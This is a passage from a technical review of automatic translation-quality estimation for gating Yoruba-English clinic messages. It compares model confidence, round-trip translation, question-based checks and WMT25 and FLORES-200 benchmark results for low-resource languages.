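| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| LaBSE: similarity of source and translation | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Log-probability is close to chance at detecting omissions because it averages over only the words in the translation, so a missing word can't lower the average. In one example, the source said that most televisions are made "in a way" to please the general public. The Spanish translation left out "in a way" and scored −0.47. By contrast, the single word "Kemet.", correctly copied into Spanish, scored −2.76, worse than the −2.40 for an invented sentence about a social security bill. Very short messages are likely to cause false rejects because the score averages over so few words.

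ALTI-T traces how much each source word contributed to the translation, and a word that contributed little was probably omitted. A gate with access to the translation model's internal calculations could use log-probability to detect hallucinations and ALTI-T to detect omissions. *OTTAWA* (2024) addresses both on the same benchmark by matching words in the source with words in the translation. HalOmi grades severity by the number of words, so omitting "not" would fall in the mildest class. None of these averages shows how often a signal would catch that omission.

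For Yoruba to English, with hallucinations and omissions counted together, log-probability scored 0.74 and COMET-QE 0.58. BLASER 2.0-QE, an estimator built on sentence representations for very many languages, scored highest at 0.77. It also had the best average over the low-resource directions, 0.79 against 0.67 for log-probability, so a broad multilingual estimator can outperform the translation model's own confidence.

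Log-probability seems to work better for translation into English, where it scored 0.74 from Yoruba and 0.81 from Manipuri, than in the opposite directions, where it scored 0.58 and 0.56. That would make it more useful for inbound gates, but the difference may have more to do with the texts than with the direction. The low-resource sentences translated into English all came from FLORES, a clean, professionally translated test set, while those translated out of English also included online comments.

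Dale and colleagues also found that artificial errors give misleading results. When they interfered with NLLB-200 to make it hallucinate, ALTI detected the errors better than log-probability did, whereas log-probability had done better on natural errors. The clinic's test for lost negations therefore has to change if the score comes from the translation model. Deleting "not" from a correct translation produces a sentence that the model did not generate, and the model may well give it a low probability. Because the errors that reach patients are generated by the model itself, the clinic would have to test model confidence on real mistranslations of its messages, which take longer to collect.

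### Likelihood in large language models

More recent work tries to make likelihood a better guide to quality. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, found that moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations of the Tower models but barely improved likelihood as a quality signal. They therefore trained for it directly. GPT-4o mini wrote 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences, and COMETKiwi-XXL, a large version of the estimator, scored them. The model then learned to give higher likelihoods to translations with higher scores by minimising

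loss = −(1/k) × Σ [(z − mean z) / sd z] × [(q − mean q) / sd q]

where k is the number of translations of one sentence, z is the model's log-likelihood for each, q is the estimator's score, and sd is the standard deviation. This is the correlation between the two with its sign reversed. A second term trains the model on the best-scoring translation.

The translations improved, and the 13-billion-parameter model's likelihood came to agree with expert ratings better than a standard COMETKiwi model did. Wu and colleagues tested that agreement only for English to German and English to Russian. The method needs no new human ratings, but COMETKiwi-XXL was itself trained on human ratings, so its blind spots can pass into the translator. The loss compares translations of the same sentence, so adding a constant to every likelihood for that sentence leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't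 ensure that a score of −0.3 means the same thing for two different messages, which a gate with a fixed threshold requires.

WMT25 provided an independent test. *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task* (Wu and Monz, 2025) describes an entry that used one calibrated model both to translate and to estimate quality. Lavie and colleagues report that the model was the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and that its score was the average token likelihood. Its segment-level agreement with human raters was 0.464, against 0.484 for COMETKiwi. On English to Italian and English to Maasai, which WMT reported separately, the figures were 0.476 and 0.485.

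This result is respectable for a by-product of translation, but on the main set it is below even Sentinel-cand, which never receives the source. The calibration also trains for exactly what WMT measures, so a gate with a fixed threshold could do worse. On the other hand, UvA-MT was mostly scoring other systems' translations. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a calibrated translator can detect its own errors, and it doesn't cover translation into English.

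### Hidden probabilities

Many of these signals are unavailable to a clinic that buys its translations. Commercial services often return the text without token probabilities, and dropout and ALTI-T require access to the model. An open model such as NLLB-200 would give the clinic all of these signals, but its translations may be worse than the commercial service's.

The clinic could also score the service's output with an open model, as UvA-MT did. The score measures how likely the open model would have been to produce the same translation. If the open model is worse at Yoruba than the service, a low score may only reflect that weakness. Sampling works with any service that can return varied translations, but many dedicated translation services return the same output every time, and ten samples cost about ten times as much as one.

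## Round-trip translation as a consistency test

A clinic can use a round-trip test to check a translation even if it can't see the translator's probabilities. One model translates the Yoruba message into English, another translates the English back into Yoruba, and a program compares the result with the original. If the two Yoruba texts are similar enough, the system accepts the English. The test requires no human ratings or access to either model's internals.

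Most research uses round trips in the opposite direction, from English into another language and back. That suits the outbound leg, which starts from an English reply. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses round trips because judging a translation directly requires a judge at least as good at the other language as the model being tested. After a round trip, the judge only has to compare two English texts. An inbound gate doesn't have this advantage because it has to compare two Yoruba texts.

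### Comparing the original with the result

The oldest comparisons count overlapping strings. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters, so chrF gives partial credit for different forms of the same word. Both penalise paraphrases. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example of "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." This round trip ranked 1,947th out of 1,997 by sentence-level BLEU.

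String overlap can also give a translation that reverses the meaning a higher score than a correct one. For an example with both texts in English, suppose the original is "She has not fed since last night" and the round trip returns "She has fed since last night." All six returned words match words in the seven-word original, so the F1 for word overlap is 0.92. A correct round trip that returns "She has not eaten since yesterday evening" matches four of the seven words and gets 0.57.

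Sentence embeddings reduce the first problem. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and the comparison is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

"That phone is broken" and "This iPhone is smashed" share no content words, so vectors of word counts give a similarity of 0. In *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, Crone, Power and Weldon (2020) got 0.505 for the same pair with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. BERTScore, a related measure, compares the vectors of individual tokens and gives less weight to common ones.

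Embeddings don't reliably solve the second problem. *SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that Sentence-BERT, a widely used encoder, gave a similarity of 93% to two sentences when one had "at least" where the other had "at most". The paper's alternative converts sentences into regular expressions, a formal notation in which a program can compare quantities and logical relations exactly. It was more accurate than the existing measures it was tested against, but a Yoruba version would need a tool that converts Yoruba sentences into regular expressions.

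Even ordinary encoders may not cover the language. Moon and colleagues had no Sentence-BERT model for Gujarati, Kazakh, Finnish or Lithuanian, and Crone and colleagues left out Nepali and Sinhala because their encoders had been trained on English text. Coverage is broader now, but the clinic should still check that its encoder rates a Yoruba sentence and its negation as clearly less similar than two paraphrases.

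### From word overlap to meaning

Early results with string overlap hurt the method's reputation. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online translators and back, then used BLEU to score both the translations and the round trips. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.04. A different measure of word overlap gave 0.61, which Somers still considered far too low to be useful. In a second experiment, one of the five translators did better on three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, than on three hard ones, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six.

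When those translators could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and translating the words back one at a time recovered much of the original. A very bad translation could therefore have an excellent round trip. Van Zaanen and Zwarts report in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation* that combining several translators did not help either.

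Somers acknowledged that the scoring might be at fault, since overlap scores rise with matching words even when the sentence makes no sense. *M-GATE* notes that when people rated the texts instead, the quality of round trips did correlate with the quality of one-way translations.

Moon and colleagues therefore kept the round trip but changed how they compared its output with the source. They used Google Translate to translate the output of systems entered at WMT in 2019 back into the source language, then compared the round-trip scores with human ratings. With BERTScore, the average system-level correlation was 0.790 for seven directions into English and 0.654 for eight directions out of English. With BLEU, the averages were 0.596 and 0.221. BERTScore on round trips also did better than YiSi-2, the best reference-free estimator that covered every direction that year.

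### Good for systems, weak for sentences

A gate needs the segment-level results, which are much lower than the system-level ones. The table shows Moon and colleagues' results for round trips scored with BERTScore. The system-level figures are Pearson correlations. The segment-level figures are the share of translation pairs that the test ranked as human raters did, minus the share it ranked the other way.

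| Direction | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarati–English | 0.729 | 0.167 |
| English–Gujarati | 0.737 | 0.494 |
| Kazakh–English | 0.889 | 0.204 |
| English–Kazakh | 0.966 | 0.579 |
| German–English | 0.654 | −0.085 |
| English–German | 0.951 | 0.194 |
| Average into English | 0.790 | 0.118 |
| Average out of English | 0.654 | 0.268 |

For Kazakh to English, 0.204 means that the test ranked about 60% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. For English to Kazakh, it ranked about 79% correctly. Kazakh to English may be harder because the test has to translate back into Kazakh and compare the texts in that language. However, chrF with a human reference also did worse into English, averaging 0.272 compared with 0.449 out of English, so some of the difference probably comes from the data. Moon and colleagues suggest that the high figures for Gujarati and Kazakh reflect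 large differences in quality between the competing systems, which make ranking easier.

They also report that the method is robust to the choice of return translator. For English to German, replacing Google Translate with a much weaker German–English model lowered the system-level correlation from 0.951 to 0.789 with BERTScore and only from 0.941 to 0.908 with Sentence-BERT. But even the weakest model tested was a usable translator into English, so the result is little evidence that the method would be as robust for a clinic translating back into Yoruba.

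Crone and colleagues tested only individual sentences. On 7,000 English–German translations from Wikipedia, scores from four encoders had correlations of 0.07 to 0.11 with human scores, hardly better than BLEU's 0.05. As in the 2020 confidence study, most of the German translations were good, so there was little variation in quality to predict. In a quicker test on English to Chinese, the correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.19 for a baseline estimator trained for the task.

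The newest large study, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026), also ranks systems. It compares round-trip scores with user ratings on LMArena, where people vote on the answers of competing models, and reports a rank correlation of 0.94. The comparison covered three models, each in two variants, and seven languages with plenty of text, such as French and Chinese. The result is good evidence that round trips can rank strong models, but very weak evidence that they can be used to check whether a single Yoruba message kept its meaning.

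Some evidence does come from low-resource languages. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model by rewarding it when English text translated into another language and back stays close to the original. Translations out of English improved, including those into Dyula, Central Aymara and Wolof, so the reward must have reflected translation quality to some extent. The study also checked fluency, because a model could in principle earn the reward with a nonsensical translation that it can decode. A clinic should be wary of using round trips to check a model trained this way, because training has already made its round trips more likely to match.

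### Questions about the back-translation

A single similarity score can hide one changed fact in a long message. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, use questions instead. A language model lists the facts in an English source text, and a classifier removes any that the text contradicts. Another model, Llama 3 70B, writes questions about the text and the remaining facts. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation, and the score is the average similarity of the paired answers:

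AskQE = (1/N) × Σ similarity(answer from source, answer from back-translation)

The clinic's English reply, before translation into Yoruba, might be "Bring her in today, and keep offering milk until you arrive." One question would be when to bring the baby in. If "today" is mistranslated as "this week", the two answers will probably differ in the same way, revealing an important error. The reply can still pass if the gate uses the average score, because one wrong answer out of four leaves a score of 0.75. A gate could instead divert the reply whenever the answer to an important question changes.

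Ki and colleagues tested AskQE on COVID-19 texts in Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, with errors inserted by GPT-4o. Word overlap between the answers was 0.815 when the error was a misspelling and 0.496 when it changed the meaning of a word or phrase. On real errors in biomedical translations, accept-or-reject decisions based on AskQE agreed with human ratings more often than those based on the other estimators tested.

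All of these translations were out of English, so the model could compare the source and its back-translation in English. For translation from Yoruba into English, it would have to answer questions about two Yoruba texts, and a reading mistake would look like a translation error. Ki and colleagues used back-translation because an English question-answering system worked better than one that had to read the translation in the target language.

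### Bad translations that pass

In a false pass, the English is wrong but the round trip matches the original. Somers's example is the idiom "tit for tat", which an online translator turned into meaningless Portuguese and then back into "tit for tat". The same could happen to a Yoruba idiom meaning that a baby is gravely ill. A word-for-word English version might give the classifier no indication of illness, but translating it word for word back into Yoruba would reproduce the idiom exactly.

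Newer translators may be less likely to repair awkward phrasing. When Skorobogat and colleagues tested idioms, ambiguous words and other difficult cases, language models instructed to translate faithfully tended to reproduce such phrasing. On average, only 35% of the idiom round trips passed. Round trips therefore expose many problems with idioms, but comparing English with English can't show how many of the passes had a bad translation in between.

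The return translator can also supply information that the first translation lost. In an example from Moon and colleagues, "Kim Jong Un" becomes "Kim" and then "Kim Jong Un" again. Similarly, if the English drops a negation, so that a parent asks whether to bring in a baby that "has been feeding since last night", the message is slightly odd, and a return translator that favours plausible text might put the negation back. If one language model does both translations, the return translation should run in a new session, because a model that still has the Yoruba message in its context can copy it.

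Ki and colleagues expected a good return translator to add errors more often than it hid them. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) shows that this expectation can fail when the translator is fine-tuned. Oksanen planted errors in farm machinery manuals in 24 European languages and used a small language model to translate the text back into English. Fine-tuning the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer reduced the share of errors visible in the English from 87% to 67%. These figures exclude removed conditions, which the automatic check could not judge reliably. The share fell from 94% to 30% for obligations weakened from "must" to "should", and from 85% to 66% for removed negations.

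Standard translation scores rose at the same time, because the model had learned what manuals usually say. Someone choosing a return translator by those scores would have picked the worse one for this job. The clinic should therefore avoid fine-tuning its return translator on past messages. If most parents who ask about coming in have babies that are not feeding, the model may learn to restore the word that the inbound translation dropped.

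Untranslated text also passes the round-trip test. Crone and colleagues found that when the first translator copied an English sentence instead of translating it, the return translator left it unchanged and the similarity was perfect. This is another reason to run a language check first.

### Good translations that fail

A false alarm occurs when the English is right but the translation back fails. In another of Somers's examples, "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Messages that mix languages can cause the same problem. Crone and colleagues found that an English sentence containing some Chinese came back entirely in English and received a very low similarity score. A mother who writes in a mix of Yoruba and English could trigger the same kind of false alarm.

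False alarms are more common for low-resource languages because the test requires translating back into the source language, which is usually the harder direction. Checking a Yoruba-to-English translation, for example, requires generating Yoruba. Aya Expanse, which kept answering in Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh, would fail the test when translating back into Kazakh, however good the English was.

Suppose the inbound leg is right 90% of the time and the return leg 60%, their errors are independent, and the return leg never hides an inbound error. A message passes only if both legs are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time, so the gate flags the other 46%. Only 10% of messages have a bad English translation, so about 22% of the flags (10/46) are correct. The table shows what happens to 1,000 messages as the return leg improves.

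| Return leg right | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 100 | 22% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

Assuming that the two legs fail independently is unrealistic, since a hard message will often cause errors in both, but dropping the assumption changes little. Even if the return leg failed on all 100 mistranslated messages, its other 300 failures would be false alarms, and 25% of the flags would be true. Errors that the return leg hides matter more. If it hid 30 of the 100 bad translations, about 16% of the flags would be true, and 30 of the 570 accepted messages would be wrong.

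The same two translators are far more useful for checking translations from English into Yoruba. Of 1,000 English replies, 400 would be mistranslated into Yoruba, and translating back into English would introduce errors in another 60. The gate would again flag 460 replies, but 87% of the flags would be correct.

Repeating the return leg could reduce false alarms on the inbound side. If the gate accepted a message when any of three return translations matched the original, and each had an independent 60% chance of being right, false alarms would fall from 360 to about 58. The actual gain would be smaller, because a model that can't translate a Yoruba word correctly will probably fail all three times. Each extra attempt also makes it more likely that an inbound error will go undetected.

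Skorobogat and colleagues' results suggest that round-trip reliability depends heavily on the languages involved. They translated English texts through four other languages and back to English. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages. On a chain of Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, it passed 78.5% of the time, which is what five independent legs would produce if each were right about 95% of the time. On a chain that included Quechua and Guarani, it passed 40% of the time, and no other model exceeded 15%. The results don't show which leg failed, and no chain included Yoruba, so the clinic would have to measure the reliability of its own return leg.

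### Thresholds from educational videos

Wang (2023), in *Applying Automated Machine Translation to Educational Video Courses*, used round-trip translation to flag doubtful sentences for volunteers to correct in a project that translated Khan Academy lessons from English into Chinese and Spanish. Wang first checked by hand 600 sentences, half from reading lessons and half from maths, that DeepL, a commercial translator, had translated into Chinese.

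When a person judged the round trips, their quality usually matched that of the translations. None of the reading sentences and 2.9% of the maths sentences had a bad translation but a good round trip. A good translation had a bad round trip in 2.3% of the reading sentences and 5.9% of the maths sentences. For example, "We'd put the seven in the ones place" came back as "We'll put seven people in one place", which made the misunderstanding visible in English.

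To automate the comparison, Wang then chose BERTScore thresholds of 0.955 for reading and 0.959 for maths. At those values, 2% of sentences passed even though the round trip had changed their meaning, but 22% of reading sentences and 29% of maths sentences were flagged even though the round trip had preserved it.

The 2% measures how well BERTScore matches a person's judgment of the round trip, which is not quite the rate of false accepts. Bad maths translations with good round trips could add as much as 2.9 percentage points, so up to about 5% of maths sentences could be accepted with a wrong translation. Wang chose the thresholds on the same 600 sentences used to test them, and 2% of 300 is only six sentences, so new lessons could easily give a different rate.

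Wang applied the reading threshold to Spanish without a similar check by hand. Between 86% and 95% of Spanish sentences passed, compared with 62% to 77% of Chinese ones. Wang took this to mean that the Spanish translations were more accurate, but Spanish may also be easier to translate back into English with the original wording intact.

Chinese and Spanish are among the best-resourced languages, and both round trips started and ended in English. The study therefore supports using round trips to check an outbound translation into a language that the return translator handles well. It doesn't support using 0.955 for Yoruba messages, where the return translation is weaker and the encoder has to compare two Yoruba texts. To set its own threshold, the clinic would need a Yoruba speaker to judge several hundred English translations directly against the original messages, and a second set of messages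 to test the threshold.

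## How well estimators work on low-resource languages

A clinic has to choose an estimator before it can set a threshold, but there is little published evidence on how well estimators work on low-resource languages. Most of it comes from two kinds of test. In the first, people rate real translations and researchers compare an estimator's scores with the ratings. This test is better because it includes bad translations, but it covers few languages. In the second, researchers check whether the estimator gives professional translations high scores. This needs no new ratings, so it can cover hundreds of languages, but an estimator that gave every translation a high score would pass.

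### Bhojpuri and Maasai at WMT25

Lavie and colleagues had human ratings for two languages with very little text: Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. About 20 systems translated the same English texts into each language. Raters scored only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, so quality differences were probably easier to detect than in a clinic's ordinary messages.

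On WMT's segment-level measure, a scorer gets credit for a pair of translations of the same text if it agrees with the rater about which is better, or if both treat the two as equal:

agreement = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

Most estimators almost never give two translations the same score, so the organisers count two scores as tied when they differ by less than a margin. For each estimator, they choose the margin that gives the best result. A scorer with no information about the translations can therefore have every pair counted as tied, and its agreement with the raters will then equal the share of pairs that the raters tied.

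WMT25 included a scorer of this kind, Sentinel-src, which receives the source text but no translation, so it can't distinguish two translations of the same text. The organisers use such controls to find test data that are too easy or that reward spurious patterns. In the table, Sentinel-src serves as a baseline for the other scorers. The table's averages cover the 14 directions that have a human reference translation, including Bhojpuri but not Maasai.

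| Scorer | Average | English–Bhojpuri | English–Maasai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-src (source only) | 0.193 | 0.141 | 0.493 |
| Sentinel-cand (translation only) | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.489 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.489 |
| MetricX-25 without a reference | 0.524 | 0.565 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA V2 | 0.533 | 0.593 | 0.489 |
| TASER without a reference | 0.499 | 0.605 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.543 |
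| Claude 4 with a plain prompt | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.555 |

Most scorers got exactly 0.489 on Maasai, most likely because they did best by treating every pair as tied. If so, they did no better than a baseline that calls every pair a tie, raters tied about half of the pairs, and COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 and GEMBA V2 gave no useful information about which Maasai translation was better. Many of those ties were probably between two worthless translations, since raters often marked a whole Maasai segment as one error, frequently because it was a hallucination.

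When Lavie and colleagues compared two sets of human error marks for Maasai, one matched the other with an F1 of 93%, far above the average of 47% across translation directions. Noise in the ratings is therefore a poor explanation for the estimators' weak performance on Maasai.

Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and two versions of TASER, all prompted language models, were the only estimators that did noticeably better than the baseline on Maasai. Claude 4 came first on Maasai but near the bottom on average. The prompt asked for whole numbers from 0 to 100, and a model that uses only a few of them will produce many ties. Those ties lose it credit where raters seldom tie and gain it credit where they often do. Claude 4 still had to tie the right pairs to beat the baseline, so its result reflects some ability to recognise broken Maasai.

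The trained estimators still did poorly on Maasai at the system level, where scores are averaged over many segments. COMETKiwi scored 0.422 and MetricX-25 without a reference scored 0.479, both below Sentinel-src at 0.546. GEMBA V2 scored highest, at 0.682, although it had been no help with individual translations. A company could reasonably use it to choose a Maasai translation system, but would have no basis for using it to gate individual translations.

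The results for Bhojpuri are more encouraging. Every scorer that received the translation beat the baseline, and the stronger prompted models scored well above COMETKiwi. But no estimator working without a reference matched chrF, which reached 0.665 by comparing each translation with a human reference.

### Why a source-blind scorer does so well

Sentinel-cand matched COMETKiwi in both languages. This may be because COMETKiwi makes little use of the source, or because the output alone carries a lot of information about translation quality. A system that writes poor Bhojpuri probably also mistranslates more often, so ranking translations by fluency would put many of them in the right order.

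The WMT figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters for a clinic. If the second is right, COMETKiwi might still detect fluent mistranslations. That ability would barely raise its WMT score, because such cases are a small share of the pairs.

The comparison may also have been unfair to COMETKiwi. Some developers train translation systems to score well on estimators of this family. Others have the system generate several candidates and keep the one with the best score. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which relied on automatic metrics, warns of a possible bias towards systems that choose their output this way.

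To check this, Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level comparison using mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, whose developers are unlikely to have tuned them on these metrics. COMETKiwi's score rose from 0.526 to 0.551, while the score of Sentinel-cand, which does not see the source, rose from 0.572 to 0.684. Tuning therefore lowered both scores but does not explain why Sentinel-cand was ahead.

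If a translator already uses COMETKiwi to choose among candidate translations, the bad translations that remain are disproportionately ones that COMETKiwi scores highly. A clinic with such a translator should therefore use a different estimator in its gate.

### Good at ranking, poor at catching failures

Lavie and colleagues' test on catastrophic translations (human scores below 10) is closer to what a gate has to do than their ranking measure is. The last column of the next table shows the test's results for Bhojpuri, beside the ranking results from above.

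| Scorer | Agreement on pairs | F1 for catastrophic translations |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | – | 78% |
| Polyic-3, a trained encoder | 0.465 | 67% |
| Claude 4 | 0.348 | 61% |
| COMETKiwi | 0.468 | 58% |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.463 | 54% |
| MetricX-25 without a reference | 0.565 | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.563 | 39% |
| TASER without a reference | 0.605 | 36% |
| GEMBA V2 | 0.593 | 25% |
| Sentinel-src | 0.141 | 18% |

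Among the scorers that received the translation, the four best at ranking were the four worst at detecting failures. GEMBA V2 did only slightly better than flagging every translation, which would give an F1 of about 18% if one translation in ten was catastrophic (10% precision and 100% recall).

This reversal could occur because a scorer orders the translations of each text correctly but gives scores that aren't comparable between texts. It could also occur because ordinary translations make up about nine tenths of the data, so a scorer can do well on the ranking measure while misjudging the failures. Either way, the clinic should not choose an estimator from a ranking table.

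The type of failure matters too. Some systems answered in a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and the automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation flagged no major problem with them. This error is visible in the translation itself, which is why Sentinel-cand could reach 54% without the source. The result is therefore relevant to checking an outbound leg, but not to detecting fluent English with the wrong meaning.

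Lavie and colleagues also warn that trained estimators tend to learn how good translations in each language usually are. The estimators are then likely to give lower and more variable scores to translations into a low-resource language, regardless of each translation's quality. A threshold chosen on German would therefore probably reject too many good translations into Bhojpuri.

The Bhojpuri results make it hard to recommend error marking as a way around this, even though it would let a gate act on the errors themselves. GemSpanEval, the best detector on average, marked only 3.7% of the Bhojpuri text that raters considered wrong (its recall). The reasoning model o3 did little better, at 8.2%, with a method that marks errors by placing tags in the translation. GemSpanEval's F1 for Maasai was 35%, its highest for any direction, but a high F1 is easier to achieve when the error is often the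 entire segment.

### Ratings for African languages

Results are similar on ratings made specifically for low-resource languages. SSA-MTE, another WMT25 challenge set, contains 12,768 human ratings for 11 pairings of African languages with English, French or Portuguese. The translations came from six commercial and open-source systems. Raters scored adequacy, or how well a translation preserves the meaning of the source, which is closer to a clinic's needs than general quality.

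Lavie and colleagues report that for most scorers, the Spearman rank correlation with the ratings was below 0.4, the level that the set's creators treat as medium agreement. For Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was about 0.1.

To see what such figures would mean for a gate, suppose that 10% of a clinic's translations are unfit, that human raters would score these lowest, and that the gate diverts the 20% with the lowest estimator scores. If estimator scores and human ratings are jointly normal, the share of unfit translations that the gate catches depends only on the correlation between them.

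| Spearman correlation | Unfit translations caught | Unfit translations accepted, per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (diverting at random) | 20% | 80 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 75 |
| 0.4 | 45% | 55 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the gate diverts 200 of every 1,000 messages and still lets through more than half of the bad translations. At 0.1, it is barely worth running. Real scores won't follow a normal distribution exactly, and an estimator might detect very bad translations better than its overall correlation suggests, but a clinic would need strong evidence of that before relying on an estimator with a correlation of 0.4.

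MetricX-25 was the strongest trained neural scorer on SSA-MTE, but chrF performed about as well. This suggests that training on other languages' ratings transferred poorly to the languages in SSA-MTE. A gate cannot use chrF itself, because chrF needs a reference translation.

### Professional translations in 41,412 directions

Human ratings exist for only a small fraction of translation directions. Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, looked for evidence about the rest. They wanted to filter training data, which requires a program to decide whether to keep each sentence pair. A gate makes the same kind of decision, though wrongly discarding a training sentence does not harm a patient.

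Ibrahim and colleagues used FLORES-200, a set of professionally translated sentences in 204 language varieties. They paired every variety with every other in both directions, which gives 204 × 203 = 41,412 directions with about 2,000 sentence pairs each. Nine estimators scored all the pairs, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. They reasoned that a reliable estimator should give professional translations scores close to 1.

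Even with the best of the nine estimators for each direction, the mean score was below 0.5 in 7,562 directions (18.3%) and between 0.5 and 0.6 in another 3,520. In those directions, a gate with a strict threshold would divert many good translations, but lowering the threshold enough to accept them might let through almost anything.

No estimator was best in every translation direction. MetricX-24 had the highest average score, 0.623, followed by a small prompted model, Qwen3-4B, at 0.616. ReMedy, an estimator trained on human preferences between translations, averaged 0.549 but came first in the most directions (39.5%). COMETKiwi averaged 0.328 and came first in about 0.1%. In nearly half of all directions, the best two estimators were less than 0.05 apart, so which of them came first may matter little.

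### Support for the source and for the target

Ibrahim and colleagues then grouped the directions by whether each estimator's documentation lists the source language, the target language, both or neither. The table gives mean scores for five of the estimators. Some figures are calculated from the study's averages and direction counts.

| Estimator | Both listed | Only target listed | Only source listed | Neither listed |
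|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| ReMedy | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Support for the target language mattered much more than support for the source. For Qwen3-4B, the mean was 0.650 when its documentation listed only the target and 0.411 when it listed only the source. The comparison is fair because both groups contain the same language pairs, in opposite directions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an estimator has to know the target language well to judge whether a translation reads naturally.

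An outbound leg resembles the column where only the source language is listed. Professional translations score 0.41 there, which suggests frequent false rejects. With a threshold taken from French, the clinic's outbound gate might send most good Yoruba replies to the fallback.

An inbound leg resembles the column in which only the target language is listed, where the scores look much better. They may look better for the wrong reason, because an estimator that can read only the English would give the same high score to "She has been feeding since last night." The figures for Qwen3-8B are consistent with this concern. Listing the source language raised its mean by 0.01 when the target was not listed and by 0.14 when it was, while listing the target raised it by 0.40 when the source was not listed and by 0.54 when it was.

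These groups mix English with many other supported languages, so they only approximate translation into English. In Dale and colleagues' study, COMET-QE did only slightly better than guessing on real translations from Yoruba into English, so having English as the target language did not make that older estimator reliable.

Documentation is also an imperfect guide to what a model has learned, because a listed language may have contributed very little training text and the training data may include unlisted languages. ReMedy's documentation lists only 36 languages, and Ibrahim and colleagues had to modify its software to accept the others.

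Results by language family are more relevant to the clinic because Yoruba belongs to the Atlantic-Congo family. The 34 Atlantic-Congo varieties, out of 204 in total, had the lowest scores of the four largest families as target languages. MetricX-24 and ReMedy did best on them but still averaged below 0.5. Most estimators also gave lower scores when the source was an Atlantic-Congo language, though MetricX-24's scores were fairly stable across source families. This stability makes it a sensible first candidate for an inbound Yoruba gate, provided it also gives low scores to bad translations.

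### No bad translations

Ibrahim and colleagues ran nine estimators only on professional translations, so their study measured how highly each one scores good translations and did not test whether it gives bad ones lower scores. An estimator that gave every pair of sentences a perfect score would have come first in all 41,412 directions. The researchers acknowledge this limit and treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable estimator.

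MetricX and ReMedy, two of the three strongest estimators in the study, are among the estimators that often gave high scores to CoDrift's fluent translations that drift from the source, so part of their success on FLORES-200 could come from leniency. Low scores are easier to interpret. If an estimator gives professional Yoruba translations 0.3 on average, the clinic can rule out any threshold much above that without collecting any ratings.

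The same limit affects the study's finding on combining estimators. The average of all nine scores had a mean of 0.463, well below the best single estimator, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that simple averaging dilutes the stronger signals. But an average can't exceed the highest score in it, so on a test that rewards high scores it can't beat the highest-scoring estimator. The result doesn't show that a combination would be worse at catching bad translations, where a low score from one estimator may be the signal the gate should use.

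A clinic could fix the design for its own translation direction with little work. It could score the professional English translations of FLORES-200's Yoruba sentences, then shuffle them so that each Yoruba sentence is paired with the translation of a different one, and score them again. The English is equally good both times, so if the scores barely fall, the estimator is ignoring the Yoruba and the clinic should drop it. An estimator that passes would still need the harder test with reversed negations and changed numbers, because those errors are much subtler than a mismatched sentence.

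### A test that does include wrong pairs

Another part of the study comes close to this. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four multilingual embedding models on 6,654 directions. For each source sentence, a program ranked all the sentences in the target language by similarity, and the test recorded the rank of the true translation. The score is the mean reciprocal rank over N sentences:

MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rank

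A model scores 1 when it ranks the true translation first, 0.5 when it ranks it second, and so on. The best model, Microsoft's Harrier, averaged 0.963. It must have ranked the true translation first at least 92.6% of the time, because every miss scores at most 0.5.

Embedding similarity therefore seems to remain useful in many directions, at least for detecting a translation unrelated to its source. Again, no model was best in every direction. Jina-v3 had the lowest average of the four, 0.828, but was the best choice for 1,540 directions, so the clinic should compare several models on Yoruba and English instead of choosing the one with the highest average.

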